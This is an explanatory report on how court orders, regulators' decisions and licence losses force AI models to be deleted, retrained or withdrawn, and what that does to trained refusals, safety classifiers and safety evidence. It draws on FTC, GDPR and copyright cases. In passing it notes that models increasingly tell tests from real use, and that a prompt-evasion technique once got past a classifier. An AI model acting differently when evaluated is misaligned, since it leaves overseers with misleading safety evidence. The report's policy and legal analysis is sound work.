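# Legal orders that force AI models to be withdrawn or retrained, and what they do to safety

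## What a legal order can do to a model and to its safeguards

Courts, regulators and governments sometimes order developers to change an artificial intelligence (AI) model or withdraw it. The order may concern the model's training data, its answers, the model itself or who may use it. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, required the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy algorithms built from unlawfully harvested Facebook data, as Wilf-Townsend recounts in *The Deletion Remedy* (2025). In 2026 the AI company Anthropic suspended its model Claude Fable 5 under US export controls and later restored it. Losing a data licence can have much the same effect. In this report, a legal shock is any court order, regulator's decision, government directive or loss of a licence that forces a developer to change or withdraw a model on a timetable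 it did not choose.

An order to withdraw or retrain a model is usually aimed at something narrow, such as a set of photographs or a dangerous ability. Its effects are wider because developers tailor much of their safety work to one model. How much of that work survives depends on which part of the system the order affects.

### How a model comes to hold what it has learned

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. The largest models may have hundreds of billions of weights. Wilf-Townsend describes the weights as the main asset a developer gets for its money, since anyone who obtains them can largely reproduce the model's abilities without repeating the training.

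The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a model into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data, and can remove duplicates, private material or dangerous knowledge. In pretraining, the network then processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but doesn't reliably behave as developers want. In fine-tuning, or post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples, and reward the answers they want while penalising the ones they don't. This stage includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse requests such as help making a weapon. Developers typically alternate between fine-tuning and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

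Pretraining also explains why nobody can simply take a document back out. At each step the training program measures the network's error on a batch of examples and shifts the weights a little in the direction that would have reduced it. In its simplest form the rule is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · g(wₜ, xₜ)

where wₜ stands for all the weights before step t, xₜ for the batch of examples, g for the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η for a small step size. The correction spreads over a vast number of weights at once, so no document gets a place of its own. It also depends on wₜ, which already carries the effects of everything the network processed earlier. Suppose a developer had recorded the correction that one newspaper article produced, and now subtracted it from the finished model. The result would not be the model that would have existed without the article, because the program calculated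 every later correction from weights that the article had already altered.

So if a developer deletes the article from its servers, the model will go on working exactly as before. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) write that an engineer can find and erase a record in a database but has no clean way to do the same for a training example in a set of weights. The dependable method is to remove the example from the dataset and train a new model from scratch. For a leading system that now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so researchers are looking for cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning.

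Models sometimes memorise passages of their training data and reproduce them nearly word for word. Wilf-Townsend concludes that near-complete copies of some training data can persist in the weights after the original files are gone. Bogen and colleagues observe that a developer could remove every copyrighted image of Spiderman from the training data and still end up with a model that draws something resembling Spiderman, because models generalise from whatever else they have learned. Complying with an order about data therefore does not guarantee compliance with an order about outputs, or vice versa.

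### Safeguards inside the weights and around them

A safeguard is anything that reduces harmful use or behaviour. Some safeguards are part of the weights, mainly trained refusals but also the effect of carefully leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Others are software or office procedures around the model, such as instructions that the developer adds to every conversation, filters on requests and answers, checks on who holds an account, and monitoring of what people do with the model. This difference matters much more when the model is withdrawn than in ordinary operation, when all the layers work together.

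Anthropic's recent products show how a model can be separate from its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable is open to the general public and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for organisations and individuals that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic kept this arrangement in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The same weights can therefore pose different risks in different products, and an order that names "the model" may leave it unclear whether it means the weights or a product.

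Trained refusals do not pass to a new model, so the developer has to train them again, and the result can differ even when the same company does the work at its own pace. According to the system card, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, though it did about as well as Mythos 5 over longer conversations. The safety instructions added to each conversation on Anthropic's own website improved both results, so a safeguard outside the weights partly made up for a weakness in them.

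Safety classifiers fare better because they are separate, usually smaller models that detect and block dangerous requests or answers, and a developer can connect them to a different main model. They may need adjusting, though, because they were set up for a particular model. Anthropic carried its biological safeguards over from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 unchanged, but it adjusted the cybersecurity ones and kept a wider safety margin there because the new model was better at attacking computers. Developers can also change a classifier while the product keeps its name. When Fable 5 came back after its suspension, it had a new classifier that blocked the evasion technique behind the export controls in over 99% of cases, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

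Some of the safeguards around a model depend on another model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer any request that a classifier flagged. An order against Opus 4.8 alone would have disabled part of the protection on Fable 5. Anthropic could have switched to refusing flagged requests, but users whose harmless requests had set off the classifier would then have received no answer.

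Account checks and monitoring depend least on the model, so a developer can usually keep them running when it replaces the model, but they do depend on records. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to detect new attacks, including attacks spread over many requests. An order to delete users' data could also cover those records if its drafters overlooked them.

All of this assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but the download does not include the safeguards around the model, and the trained refusals become easier to remove. The developer cannot recall the copies. An order can bind the developer, and perhaps other companies within the court's reach, but it cannot retrieve weights from every private machine.

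### Why safety evidence belongs to one version

Developers test a model before release, and the more careful ones assemble the results into a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given context of operation. It consists of claims (for instance, that the model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack), evidence such as test results, and the reasoning that links the evidence to the claims.

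The method comes from industries like aviation and nuclear power, where the system under examination stays fixed. Manufacturers freeze aircraft software after certification, for example. AI developers keep retraining and fine-tuning their models and adding tools, and Lee and colleagues conclude that these changes "invalidate static evidence". A test shows how particular weights behaved inside a particular system. If the weights change, the old result is still a reason to expect similar behaviour, but it is not a measurement of the new model. Changing the surrounding system has a similar but milder effect, since instructions and tools also shape what a model does. Companies that build products on somebody else's model are in a worse position, because the supplier may replace the model without their consent, and their own safety evidence then lapses.

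Unless Anthropic's system card states otherwise, its results come from the final snapshots of the model, and each section specifies whether the testers used Fable or Mythos. There are also earlier snapshots from training and a version without safeguards that the company uses for tests. If Anthropic went back to an earlier snapshot to satisfy an order, most of the published results would not describe that snapshot, and it might lack safety training that came later.

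Evidence about a withdrawn model can still support an argument about the dangers of its successor if the developer built the two similarly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a structured argument about the dangers of specified models, includes one claim that rests on experience with the company's earlier models and another about the training processes behind the current ones. The comparison between a withdrawn model and its replacement is weaker if the replacement was rushed or trained on very different data.

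The safety evidence that an order destroys is itself limited. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, treats safety cases for AI as an aspiration and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that tests before release do not reliably predict how a system performs in real use, and that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Some evidence comes only after release, when monitoring finds failures that the tests missed, and a new model starts without that evidence.

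### The five things an order may demand

The demands that courts and authorities make of developers come down to five, and a single order may combine several of them.

| Demand | The weights | The surrounding safeguards | The test evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete data | Stay as they are, with whatever the model learned from the data | Mostly stay; monitoring suffers if the order covers usage records | Still applies, but investigators can no longer trace behaviour back to the deleted data |
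| Block outputs | Stay as they are | Gain a new filter | Tests of the bare model still apply; the developer must test the filter and the system around it |
| Remove data's influence | Change, through retraining or unlearning | Can stay, but need fresh adjustment and testing | Describes the old weights; the developer must repeat the tests |
| Delete the model | Cease to exist, wherever the order reaches | Can move to another model, unless the order covers them too | Becomes a historical record that nobody can check or extend |
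| Cut off access | Can remain in storage | Stand idle, ready for the model's return | Applies again if the same version returns in the same system; does not cover the model that users turn to meanwhile |

The FTC has required companies to delete any work product that "originated, in whole or in part" from unlawful data. A safety classifier is itself a trained model, so an order in those words could require a developer to delete the classifier along with the model it protects, if the developer trained the classifier on the same data or on that model's answers.

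Users lose the service whether a legal order makes the developer delete a model or only cut off access to it. The difference matters for safety because a developer that keeps the weights can still rerun a disputed test, investigate an incident that comes to light later, or restore the model if a higher court reverses the order. But stored weights can also be stolen or quietly put back into use, so an authority that thinks a model is truly dangerous may want them destroyed.

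### Two directions of effect

An order can make people safer by removing a dangerous model. If a model gives attackers help they could not find elsewhere, or keeps disclosing private information, ending access to it stops the harm from that model, whereas a fine would leave it running.

An order can also remove a well-tested model and leave something worse in its place. Users who still have work to do may move to an older model or a hastily trained replacement from the same company, a competitor's product, or an open-weight model that nobody monitors. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it ran an automated attacker against several of its models to see whether they would complete short tasks related to offensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 resisted better than the company's earlier public models, including Opus 4.6, which had no classifier to block such requests. On that measure, a forced return to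 Opus 4.6 would have made safety worse. However, an older model can usually do less damage, and Anthropic chose an older model to handle the requests that Fable 5's classifiers flagged. Any comparison has to consider both what the substitute can do and how well its safeguards restrain it.

The legal basis for an order only partly indicates whether it will improve or reduce safety. In *AI Disgorgement or AI Recalls*, a review of recent scholarship, Kaminski (2025) reports that the legal scholar Christina Lee distinguishes deleting a model because its developer obtained the training data unlawfully from recalling it because its use harms people. A recall is at least meant to remove a danger. Deletion over data may remove either a dangerous model or a harmless one because, as Wilf-Townsend objects, the FTC's formula requires no connection between the unlawful data and what the model does. But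 a recall can also reduce safety if the model's replacement is worse.

An order to delete a model can remove both a harm and the model's safeguards. For example, a medical chatbot might occasionally recite real patients' records, but its developer might also have tested it for years and trained it to refuse dangerous requests about drugs. Deleting the chatbot would protect those patients, but the people who relied on it for advice would ask another system, and their safety would depend on how that system answers.

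## Reading an order under privacy or consumer-protection law

A few definitions in the order determine whether the developer of that medical chatbot must delete only the patients' records or the chatbot too. They also determine what happens to any classifier that blocks dangerous questions about drugs. A reader needs to establish which data the order covers, which models count as derived from that data, how soon they must be deleted and what proof the authority will accept. Most of the known examples come from the FTC, which has changed its wording several times since 2019 and has recently settled privacy cases without demanding deletion.

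### How the FTC's wording changed

The FTC's *Final Order* against Cambridge Analytica, from November 2019, required the company to delete personal information it had collected through GSRApp, a Facebook application. The company also had to delete any "information or work product" that came from this data "in whole or in part", and the order names algorithms and equations as examples. Because of the words "in part", a model falls under the order even if almost all of its training data was lawful. Because the order also covers "information", it can apply to a spreadsheet of test results compiled from the data.

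The case showed little about how this would work in practice. Cambridge Analytica did not oppose the FTC's motion and had closed in 2018, so the order's practical impact was unclear, according to The Hill's *FTC rules Cambridge Analytica engaged in ‘deceptive practices’ with Facebook data mining*.

Everalbum, which ran a photo app called Ever, was still in business when the FTC settled with it in 2021. The FTC alleged that between 2017 and 2019 the company combined millions of facial images from users' photos with public datasets to develop its own face recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* defined "Affected Work Product" as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from Ever's users. This is narrower than the Cambridge Analytica wording, which also covered other kinds of work product.

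The Everalbum order is stricter about models than about face embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent people's faces. The company could keep a person's embedding if that person gave express consent within ninety days. The definition of Affected Work Product contains no such exception, so this late consent could not save the model. Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* recounts that in January 2022 the company, by then called Paravision, reported to the FTC that it had deleted the Affected Work Product.

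Ring, the home-security company owned by Amazon, obtained softer terms. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) concerns recordings from before March 2018 that Ring's employees or contractors had reviewed and annotated for research. In the order, Affected Work Product means only models that Ring has identified, or could reasonably identify, as having come from that work. Ring could also keep a model if deleting it was "technically infeasible". Deleting a file of weights is seldom hard, so this exception probably matters most for models that a company has built into devices or merged with other software.

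| | Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Everalbum, 2021 | Ring, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Personal information from GSRApp | Photos and videos from deactivated accounts; face embeddings without consent | Annotated recordings from before March 2018; face embeddings from the same period |
| Derived material | Any information or work product, including algorithms | Models and algorithms | Models and algorithms that Ring can reasonably identify |
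| Time to delete models | 10 days after the order takes effect | 90 days after the order's issue | 90 days after the court enters the order |
| Proof | Sworn statement within 30 days | Sworn statement within 90 days, with details of anything kept | Sworn statement within 90 days; the chief executive must explain any claim that deletion is infeasible |

A deadline's starting date can matter as much as its length. The Cambridge Analytica order took effect on the sixtieth day after service, so the company had about seventy days from service to delete its algorithms.

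A reader should also check whether the exceptions to a duty to delete cover the same material as the duty itself. Cambridge Analytica could keep material that a government agency requested or that the law required it to preserve, but this exception mentions only "information", whereas the duty to delete covers "information or work product". A lawyer could therefore argue that the exception did not protect an algorithm. The FTC avoided this problem in the Everalbum order by listing Affected Work Product among the things the company may keep for such reasons. Where the order's wording is unclear, the Everalbum agreement allows the parties to use the FTC's complaint to interpret it. They may not use an understanding that appears in neither the order nor the agreement to change the order's meaning, so a developer should not rely on an informal assurance that a model falls outside an order.

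### What the definitions do to safeguards

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chatbot on conversations it had no right to use. It also trains a classifier on them to detect users at risk of suicide, and later trains a smaller model on the chatbot's answers. The Cambridge Analytica wording would cover the chatbot, the classifier, the smaller model and any safety-test results derived from the conversations. Under the Everalbum wording, the developer could keep the test results but would still have to delete the classifier.

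The smaller model is a harder case under the Everalbum wording, because its developer trained it on the chatbot's answers, not on the conversations themselves. The developer arguably made it "in part using" the conversations, since the chatbot would have answered differently without them, but one could also read the definition as covering only the first model. The lawyers Gesser, Rubin and Gressel warn that many models' outputs serve as inputs for other models, so an order may require the destruction of several models in a chain. A developer that uses one model to filter the next model's training data, or to grade its answers during safety training, has such chains throughout its work.

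Poor records can increase or reduce what a company must delete. Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argued in CyberScoop's *The FTC's biggest AI enforcement tool* that a company which hasn't tracked its data will probably have to delete too much, because the regulator is unlikely to be charitable. That is a reasonable expectation under the Everalbum definition, which depends on what went into a model. Ring's definition, however, exempts a model if the company cannot reasonably identify where it came from. The word "reasonably" should stop a company from refusing to look, but poor records may still let it keep a classifier that it would otherwise have to delete.

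None of these deletion clauses requires anyone to check whether a model protects people before the company destroys it. The clauses make exceptions only for legal duties, requests from government agencies and, in Ring's case, technical feasibility. A company that wanted to preserve a classifier for safety reasons might ask an agency to request it. But the Everalbum exception only allows the company to keep and disclose the material. It does not mention using it, so the company would still have to settle with the FTC whether it could keep using the classifier to protect users.

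The Ring order did require the company to set up a security programme that included testing its products for vulnerabilities before any material software update, and a new detection model could well count as such an update. But Ring had 180 days to establish the programme and only 90 to delete the models, so a replacement could have gone into service before the programme existed. The tests also concern hacking, and would not show whether a new model was worse than the old one at recognising a person at the door.

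### Small models and uncontested orders

The FTC used the remedy repeatedly in 2022 and 2023. In March 2022 a court approved its settlement over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children from the company formerly called Weight Watchers. The FTC and the Department of Justice alleged that the app had collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. The company paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data and any models built on it. A commentary on JD Supra noted that nothing indicated which algorithms this covered, or whether any existed. The FTC reached a similar settlement with Edmodo, an education company, in 2023.

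The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023 was different because the agency objected to what the system did. Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot suspected shoplifters, and according to the complaint, false matches led staff to follow innocent customers, ban them or call the police. The FTC required the company to delete the images and any models derived from them. Mintz describes this as the FTC's first use of its power over unfair practices against an allegedly discriminatory use of AI. Deletion removed a source of harm here, whereas in the Kurbo case nobody had alleged that the algorithms themselves hurt anyone. But Rite Aid's system was also a security measure, so the full effect on safety also depends on what the shops used in its place.

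The models in these cases were small by the standards of 2026, and their datasets were tiny beside that of a leading language model. Everalbum had millions of facial images, and CyberScoop's *FTC, DOJ settle with WW weight loss app* put the number of children in the Kurbo case in the thousands. A company with a lawful collection of a few million photographs can train a new face-recognition model in days or weeks, so a ninety-day deadline would leave it time for testing. A leading general-purpose model can need months for pretraining alone, so the same deadline would force its developer to withdraw it without a replacement or release one it had barely tested.

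These precedents also carry less legal weight than their number suggests. Cambridge Analytica did not contest its order, and the other companies settled. Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, defended deletion by arguing that companies should not profit from illegally collected data or from any algorithm they developed with it. She based the FTC's authority to require it on its power to order relief "reasonably tailored" to the violation. Gesser and colleagues point out that the FTC can often obtain terms in a settlement that a court might not grant. They also say the remedy became attractive because the Supreme Court, in *AMG Capital Management*, had stopped the FTC from using one of its main statutory powers to recover money. Since no company in these cases fought deletion to a judgment, no judge had to decide whether unlawful use of some data justified deleting an entire model,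 or consider what would protect the model's users afterwards.

### The retreat of 2025 and 2026

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House instructed the FTC to review its existing orders and, where appropriate, seek to modify or set aside any that "unduly burden AI ...". That December the FTC cancelled its year-old order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. The order had banned Rytr from offering any service for generating consumer reviews, because the previous commissioners believed customers would use it to write fake ones.

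In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the agency's new leadership concluded that the original complaint did not establish a violation. The complaint did not allege that anyone had published the reviews, or that Rytr knew of customers using them to deceive people. The FTC also said the tool had legitimate uses, such as drafting text for a customer to edit. So the FTC did consider harm to consumers, but found that its predecessors had offered no evidence of any.

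The reversal was unusual. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, the FTC has reopened an order on its own initiative only a handful of times in 25 years, and it nearly always modified the order rather than cancelling it. The Rytr reversal is not a precedent against model deletion, because the order banned a service and did not depend on where the training data came from. It matters to developers under older deletion orders mainly because it shows that the FTC will revisit settled cases. A reversal may come too late to help them much. Rytr could start offering its review tool again, but a company that destroyed a model within ninety days would have to train it again.

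The settlement with the dating service OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas, which the FTC filed in March 2026, is closer to the Everalbum case. According to the FTC, despite promises in its privacy policy, OkCupid gave the AI company Clarifai access to nearly three million users' photos, along with location and other information. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai, which wanted the photos to train face recognition. OkCupid placed no contractual restrictions on their use.

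The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) requires no deletion of data or models. The Everalbum wording would have required the deletion of any model that Clarifai developed with the photos. The 2026 order instead forbids OkCupid and Match to misrepresent their privacy practices and requires them to keep records and report on compliance. Clarifai was not a defendant, and the proposed order gives it no duties.

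Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reported that Clarifai certified to the FTC on April 7 that it had deleted the data. On April 16 the company told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, and Reuters mentioned no order requiring the deletion. The evidence is stronger for the data than for the models, because Reuters saw the certificate covering the data, while the statement about the models came from Trahan's office. An order like Everalbum's would have required a sworn statement about both.

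Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use, so outsiders can't easily judge the effect on safety. The company sells technology that identifies people in images and has worked for the US military, so some customers might have relied on the deleted models for security. But Clarifai obtained the photos in 2014, so the models might have been out of use for years.

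On the day the FTC announced the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that people regard deletion of data and algorithms as one of "the more extreme measures". He added that every option was still available, but that a remedy had to solve the problem. In *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, Hughes and Whitford (2026) noted that the FTC's $10 million children's privacy settlement with Disney did not require deletion either. Deletion is therefore less likely in a new FTC case, but the agency has not ruled it out. Hogan Lovells expects that state regulators may take over some enforcement, and they could borrow the wording of older FTC deletion orders.

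The FTC's newer concern with deception could also affect how a developer complies with another authority's order. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) explains that in July 2026 the agency proposed a policy statement under which an AI company may be deceiving consumers if it steers a system's answers towards undisclosed objectives. Disclosure reduces this risk only if it is clear and not buried in fine print. A developer that suppresses certain answers because a European regulator requires it would be prudent to tell its American users.

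### When European law reaches the weights

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have a company erase their personal data in certain circumstances, for instance if the company processed it unlawfully. The company must act without undue delay, and normally has one month to respond to a request, with up to two more for complicated ones. National regulators can also order erasure or prohibit the processing. Article 17 does not mention AI models, so whether it applies to a model depends largely on whether the model's weights contain personal data.

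In December 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued Opinion 28/2024 on when AI models count as anonymous. The Board rejected the view that a model is always anonymous because it stores numbers rather than documents. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if, for every person concerned, both the likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model and the likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident, are insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

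A developer therefore has to prove anonymity with evidence about a particular model. The Board lists as evidence the choice of training sources, steps to reduce or obscure personal data, measures that prevent the model from revealing it, and tests against known attacks. These attacks include attempts to make the model recite its training data or to determine whether a certain person's record was in the training set. If the developer retrains the model, it will have to repeat these tests along with its safety tests.

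The Board then considered models that developers had trained unlawfully. If the weights still contain personal data, the original violation may make later use of the model unlawful too, so another company that adopts the model should check how the developer obtained the data. But if the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone puts it into use, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, and the earlier violation should not affect whether that operation is lawful. Under the FTC's formula, by contrast, a model's history is enough to justify an order against it, whatever its weights now contain.

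Regulators can respond to unlawful training by imposing a fine, temporarily restricting the processing or ordering the developer to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that erasure is not possible, they may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided the measure is proportionate. Because of this proviso, a developer can explain which safeguards would be lost with the model. However, the Opinion contains no method for weighing that loss, and it is guidance for regulators, not an order against any company.

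In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR that would soften the duty to remove sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or sexual orientation, from AI models. A developer would have to try to keep such data out of its training sets and remove any it later found. If removal took disproportionate effort, for example because it meant re-engineering the model, the developer could leave the data in place but would have to prevent the model from using it in answers and keep it from reaching third parties.

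For safety, that would usually be less disruptive, since the developer would keep the weights and the tests done on them and add a filter. But the sensitive data would stay in the weights, and someone who stole them might extract it without going through the filter. The special rule would not cover ordinary personal data such as a home address. A Commission proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopt it, and they may change the wording, so a developer should check what they have enacted before relying on the rule.

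### South Korea's order and the cases of Grok and DeepSeek

In January 2025 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission ordered the Chinese payment company Alipay to destroy a model that scored how likely each customer was to have too little money for a purchase. Alipay had built the model using data on about 40 million users, which Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service, had sent it without valid consent. Alipay supplied the scores to Apple. The commission also fined Kakao Pay and Apple.

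In this order, a regulator outside the United States required a model to be destroyed because of the data behind it. The case is little guide to safeguards in more general systems, because the score protected a business against unpaid bills. Losing it might have cost Apple some money, whereas losing a chatbot's refusals or a classifier for biological weapons could endanger people.

Regulators' better-known interventions against chatbots have mostly concerned data or access. In 2024, after the Irish regulator went to court, the social network X agreed to stop using certain posts by European users to train its chatbot, Grok. The regulator opened another inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025. In January 2025 the Italian regulator barred the Chinese developer DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea the next month, and in April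 South Korea's privacy commission recommended that it delete the prompts it had sent to a company affiliated with ByteDance. The measures against DeepSeek could protect people who typed private information into the app, but they did not affect the model's weights, which anyone could still download and run without the app or any safeguards around it.

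## Reading a copyright judgment, settlement or licence

Under copyright law, as under European privacy law, it matters what a model's weights contain. If they hold a copy of somebody's work, a developer may infringe copyright merely by storing the model, even if no user ever asks for the work. If only the training files are unlawful copies, the developer can delete them and keep the model. If only the outputs infringe, the developer can keep the model and stop those outputs. Anyone reading a judgment, settlement or licence should therefore first work out whether it covers the weights, the training files or the outputs. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London gave opposite answers, one week apart, on whether a model's weights held copies of the works at issue.

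### Munich: the weights as a copy

GEMA, a German society that manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. The lyrics were in the training data of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI did not deny. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the chorus of a song was. They used both the standard chatbot and custom versions with web search switched off, and had instructed the custom versions to act as experts who knew all lyrics.

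Munich's Regional Court I (LG München I) ruled largely for GEMA on November 11, 2025. The court compared the chatbot's answers with the original lyrics and concluded that the models had memorised them (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025). It held that memorisation is legally reproduction, because the text is physically fixed in the model and someone can make it perceptible again with technical help. GEMA did not have to identify which weights held which song.

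The legal scholar Andres Guadamuz points out on his blog, TechnoLlama, how little text this rested on. The chatbot produced 25 consecutive words of one song and just over 70 words of another, and for some songs only about 15 words, with errors. Guadamuz accepts that the models reproduced parts of the lyrics but rejects the court's description of the lyrics as stored in them. He would draw the line at the outputs, since they are the only evidence that a model has memorised anything. That approach would also be less disruptive, because a developer could comply without changing the weights.

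OpenAI relied on an exception in EU law for text and data mining, which lets people copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer, unless the owner has reserved the right. The court held that the exception covers copies made while assembling a training dataset, but not copies that remain in the finished model. Guadamuz reads the judgment to mean that training on copyrighted works falls outside the exception if developers cannot prevent memorisation. He objects that models memorise only some of their training data. If the court's view stands, a developer that keeps its model from memorising works will be in a much stronger position than one that only hides what the model has memorised.

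In July 2026 Munich Regional Court I (2026) applied the same reasoning to music in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose service generates songs from written requests. GEMA's staff and lawyers entered a song's lyrics, title and musical style but nothing about its melody, and Suno produced recognisable versions of the originals. One song took 176 identical attempts and another took four. The court decided that the failed attempts showed only that the model did not infringe every time. According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* (2026), the judges compared the weights to compressed formats such as MP3, which also discard detail but still hold a copy.

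| | GEMA v OpenAI, November 2025 | GEMA v Suno, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Nine song lyrics | Five songs and the refrain of a sixth |
| Models named | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Suno v3.5 and v4 |
| Weights | OpenAI may not reproduce the lyrics in language models | Suno may not store the songs in the parameters of such a model in Germany |
| Training | No separate prohibition | Suno may not copy the songs in the United States to train a music model |
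| Service and outputs | OpenAI may not reproduce the lyrics, or altered versions, in a chatbot's answers | Suno may not offer such a model in Germany, or distribute altered versions of the songs |
| Penalty | Up to €250,000 per violation, or detention | Up to €250,000 per violation, or detention |
| Security for early enforcement | €200,000 for each of two prohibitions | €150,000 for each of four prohibitions |

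Both orders deal with the weights and the outputs separately, so a developer might satisfy one prohibition by filtering outputs while still breaching the other. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the court recognised how hard it is to remove training data from a model, but still left the developer responsible for preventing further infringement. The law firm suggests combining filters, internal rules, licences and retraining for future versions.

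The orders name particular models as examples of what the court prohibited, so a successor that memorised the same lyrics would probably violate the OpenAI order too. OpenAI had already withdrawn GPT-4 from its German chatbot in April 2025, more than six months before the judgment, but its developers still need to know whether each later model has memorised the nine songs in its weights.

Where a model is stored and offered also matters. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* describes the order as covering storage on infrastructure in Germany, and OpenAI ran its models on servers in several European countries. Moving the weights out of Germany might satisfy that prohibition, but not the one on outputs. It would not be enough for Suno, which is also barred from offering German users a model containing the songs. Suno could exclude Germany altogether and keep its weights,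 and any tests of them, elsewhere.

An appeal does not automatically suspend either order. GEMA can enforce the prohibitions before the appeal ends if it provides security, which is money to compensate the defendant if the judgment is overturned. The security for the two prohibitions against OpenAI is €400,000, which is tiny compared with the cost of retraining a leading model. A developer in this position should prepare to comply while it appeals, and ask the higher court for a stay.

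OpenAI filed its appeal in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026). The appeal was still pending in August 2026, when Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) was published. The Suno judgment was also open to appeal when the court issued it. The EU's highest court may eventually have to decide whether weights can be copies. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reported that one of that court's advisers has suggested Google could be liable for answers from its Gemini chatbot that infringe copyright. Such advice does not bind the court, and liability for answers would not settle whether weights can be copies.

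The Munich court considered the public interest in Suno's case, at least for the part of the order that US law governs. It reasoned that Suno could avoid the injunction by taking a licence, which GEMA was willing to grant, and that other companies could still offer similar tools. This reasoning is fair for a music generator but would be incomplete for a general-purpose chatbot, because the other companies' models might have weaker safeguards.

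### London: a model that is not an infringing copy

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty pursued its claims about copying during training until closing submissions, then abandoned them. This left a claim of secondary infringement (Popple and Acton, 2026). Getty had to show that Stability had imported or distributed an "article" in the UK that was an infringing copy of Getty's works, and that Stability knew or had reason to believe this.

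The High Court rejected Getty's copyright claim because the weights did not reproduce the photographs, according to New Law Journal's *AI copyright clash* (2025). Getty won a limited victory on trade marks because early versions of Stable Diffusion had generated images with the watermark of iStock, a Getty brand. Stability could fix this kind of infringement by preventing the watermarks from appearing.

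The two courts disagree less than their results suggest. The Munich claimant had obtained recognisable lyrics from the models with simple questions, and lyrics tend to appear on many websites, which makes memorisation more likely. The London court was dealing with a different kind of model and found no copies in its weights. The Munich judges wrote in the Suno case that not all models memorise their training data. A developer therefore needs evidence about what a particular version has memorised, because it can't safely assume that every model is lawful in Britain or unlawful in Germany.

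The English appeal could make the contents of the weights less important. Under the UK statute, an imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. If the Court of Appeal applied that rule to a model trained abroad, how the developer made the model could matter even if none of the photographs could be recovered from it, much as it does under the FTC's deletion formula.

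On December 16, 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave Getty permission to appeal. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (High Court of Justice, 2025), she said that no court had considered the legal question of what "infringing copy" means for an AI model, and that the answer could affect software in general. She refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark findings. The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

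Because Stability had already retired every version of the model at issue and had given a voluntary undertaking, the judge declined to attach a penal notice, which warns that disobedience may be punished as contempt of court. In Munich, Suno argued that the claim over training was moot, but the court rejected this because Suno had not shown that the conduct would not happen again. So withdrawing a model can soften an order without ending the case. A defeat for Stability would not force it to switch off the disputed versions, since it has already retired them, but the ruling could affect newer models made in the same way.

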